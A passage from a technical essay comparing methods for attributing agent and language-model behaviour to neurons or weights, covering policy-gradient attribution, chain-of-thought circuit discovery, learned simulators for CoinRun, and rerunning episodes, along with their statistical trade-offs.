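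The path runs from zero to the actual activation. This matches suppression, but enhancement pushes the activation beyond the end of the path. Li and colleagues tried other reference values on GSM8K. With enhancement, accuracy was 84.6% using zero, 84.5% using the average activation and 84.0% using random noise. With suppression, it was 11%, 21% and 78% respectively. Because even random noise produced most of the gain from enhancement, that gain is weak evidence that the neurons' scores are correct.

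Li and colleagues also had the model sample tokens when they computed the scores, but always take the most probable token in the main tests. Under this greedy decoding, a small change in an activation doesn't change the output unless it makes another token the most probable, in which case the rest of the solution can change completely. An expected reward over sampled solutions varies smoothly, so its gradient doesn't necessarily predict what happens under greedy decoding. However, enhancement also helped in a separate test with sampling. The share of problems with a correct answer among eight attempts rose from 93.8% to 94.8% on GSM8K, from 76.4% to 77.8% on MATH-500 and from 25.1% to 32.6% on AIME.

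Li and colleagues also compared their selection with a rough measure of mediation. They set random groups of neurons to zero while the model wrote its solutions, then kept the groups whose removal lowered accuracy the most. The overlap between these neurons and those chosen by Integrated Policy Gradient was 0.305 and 0.246 in two models, well above the 0.064 for random neurons, but most of the selected neurons still differed. Some of this disagreement may arise because the comparison keeps unimportant neurons that happen to be grouped with important ones.

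### Circuits that work through a chain of thought

The Alignment Forum post *circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy* proposes a similar method for finding circuits in models that reason in writing before they answer. It assigns each component a variable z, where the component keeps its normal activation at z = 1 and takes its value from a corrupted input at z = 0. The method samples many chains of thought at several settings between 0 and 1, then uses the score-function identity to estimate how each component's z affects the expected loss.

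The chains come from the partly corrupted model at each setting, so the proposal avoids the sampling problem in Li and colleagues' formula. But its formula is complete only if the loss depends only on the sampled text, such as whether the answer is correct. If the loss also compares the two models' output probabilities, the dial affects the loss directly, and the gradient needs another term, E[∂D/∂z], where D is the loss for one chain. The method also needs a corrupted version of each newly written token, which is easy to define when a task only swaps names but much harder for free-form reasoning.

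The proposal's author hadn't implemented it. One practical obstacle was that vLLM, a common program for generating text quickly, couldn't mix normal and corrupted activations.

A reader objected that long chains of reasoning may be too chaotic for this kind of estimate, because changing one early word can alter everything after it. The author replied that if the system is truly chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the expectation. But if the neurons' effects are fairly regular and only the gradient estimate is erratic, it might be better to sample many chains with and without the neuron active and compare the results.

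I think the first part of the reply is too pessimistic. Chaos makes individual chains unpredictable, but their average can still be easy to measure. If the reward is 0 or 1, the average over 400 independent chains has a standard error of at most 0.025, however chaotic the reasoning is. The gradient is harder to estimate because it multiplies the reward by a sum over every token, and this sum can vary widely between long chains.

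The author also cites evidence that policy gradients are less affected by chaos than the main alternative, which holds the random draws fixed and differentiates through everything that follows. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) calls this alternative the pathwise estimator. In Parmas and colleagues' experiments on simulated control tasks, even millions of simulated trajectories would have been too few for an accurate pathwise gradient, while their score-function methods needed only a few hundred. But the randomness in those methods came from a model of the physics rather than from the choice of actions, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

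*Matryoshka attribution* also learns from whole responses, but it ranks weights instead of activations. It used reinforcement learning, with a judge model's scores as the reward, to find which weight changes from fine-tuning made Llama-3.1-8B refuse requests. Restoring the top-ranked 1% of weights to their values before fine-tuning removed refusals while preserving the model's other abilities. This confirms the effect of the whole set on complete responses, but not the score of any single weight.

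### Differentiable simulators

If the environment isn't differentiable, another option is to replace it with a differentiable neural network that simulates it. *Saliency as causality* tries this with an agent that plays CoinRun. The paper trains a recurrent network to generate the game's next frames from the agent's actions, keeping the agent's weights fixed. A backward pass can then run from an action back through both the simulated game and the agent to activations many frames earlier.

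In one simulated episode, the agent jumps over a saw at the 20th step. The gradients indicate that the saw in the image contributed to the jump, and so did a direction in the agent's hidden state that responds to saws. To test whether such directions were labeled correctly, the researchers swapped them. Whenever the hidden state was about to move in the saw direction, they moved it in the direction for boxes, which are safe to land on. The draft reports that the agent then jumped onto saws much more often, and that a similar swap made it jump into chasms. But the statistics for both tests are still marked "TODO", so the size of the effects is unknown. The swaps also don't test whether the gradients predicted the size of the directions' effects, only what the directions represent.

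The draft lists several limits. The researchers used plain black backgrounds to make the game easier to simulate, but the simulator still made mistakes, such as continuing the game after the agent reached the coin. CaveFlyer, a game with richer dynamics, seemed too complex for a simulator of that size. The simulations also followed only the agent's most probable actions, and the method works only if the whole agent is differentiable.

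Long simulations bring back the problem of chaos. Over fifty steps, a small change multiplied by 1.2 at each step grows about 9,100 times, while one multiplied by 0.8 almost vanishes. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) differentiated through a physics simulation of a walking robot. The reward, averaged over the policy's random choices, changed smoothly with the policy's weights, but the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. Estimating the gradient only from the outcomes of randomly perturbed runs avoids this growth but works poorly when there are many variables.

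A learned simulator can be smoother than the real system. *PWM* (2024) found that for a chaotic double pendulum, learned models gave gradients with less variance and a stronger signal than the true equations of motion did, and concluded that these gradients are more informative for training a policy. To explain a policy, the gradient must also match the effect of an intervention in the real environment, and a low-variance gradient can still be wrong. A simulator can correctly predict every frame in its training data but still respond wrongly to a small change absent from that data.

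### Rerunning the episode

The direct way to test whether a neuron matters is to change it, run complete episodes in the real environment, and compare the outcomes. This includes every route by which the neuron affects the outcome and requires no derivatives. The CoinRun edits described earlier used this method.

| Method | Through memory | Through sampled actions | Through the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
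| Gradient of the current action's probability | No | No | No |
| Backpropagation through a recorded episode | Yes | No | No |
| Score-function identity, differentiating every later action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Policy Gradient, as its formula stands | No | Yes | Yes, through the effects of actions |
| Learned simulator | Yes | Only with an approximate slope for the choice | As far as the simulator is accurate |
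| Rerunning episodes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even an exact policy gradient is a local slope, so it can mispredict the effect of a large change. In the van example, changing e from 1 to 0 lowers the probability of edging out from 0.5 to 0.12. The overall probability of braking falls from 0.50 to 0.21, a drop of 0.29, while the gradient predicts a drop of 0.38.

Reruns take a lot of computation because random variation can hide a small effect. To measure a drop in accuracy from 82% to 80% with a standard error of one percentage point, a researcher needs about 3,100 independent solutions from each version of the model. Testing each of the 1,536 neurons in one layer of the Qwen model would take about 4.7 million solutions. Li and colleagues' attribution for that model took two hours on a single graphics processor. As with patching, it makes sense to screen with gradients first and rerun episodes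 only for a few dozen candidates and some randomly chosen neurons with similar activation.

The experimenter also has to choose when to intervene during the rerun. Changing a neuron at one step tests its role in that decision and its consequences, while changing it throughout the episode tests its general role in the behavior. Activation patching is straightforward only for a single step, because once the episodes diverge, step 50 of one may have no counterpart in the other from which to copy an activation. An intervention that lasts the whole episode usually has to replace the neuron's activation with a constant or a rescaled version of its current value, and the gradient estimate should use the same change.
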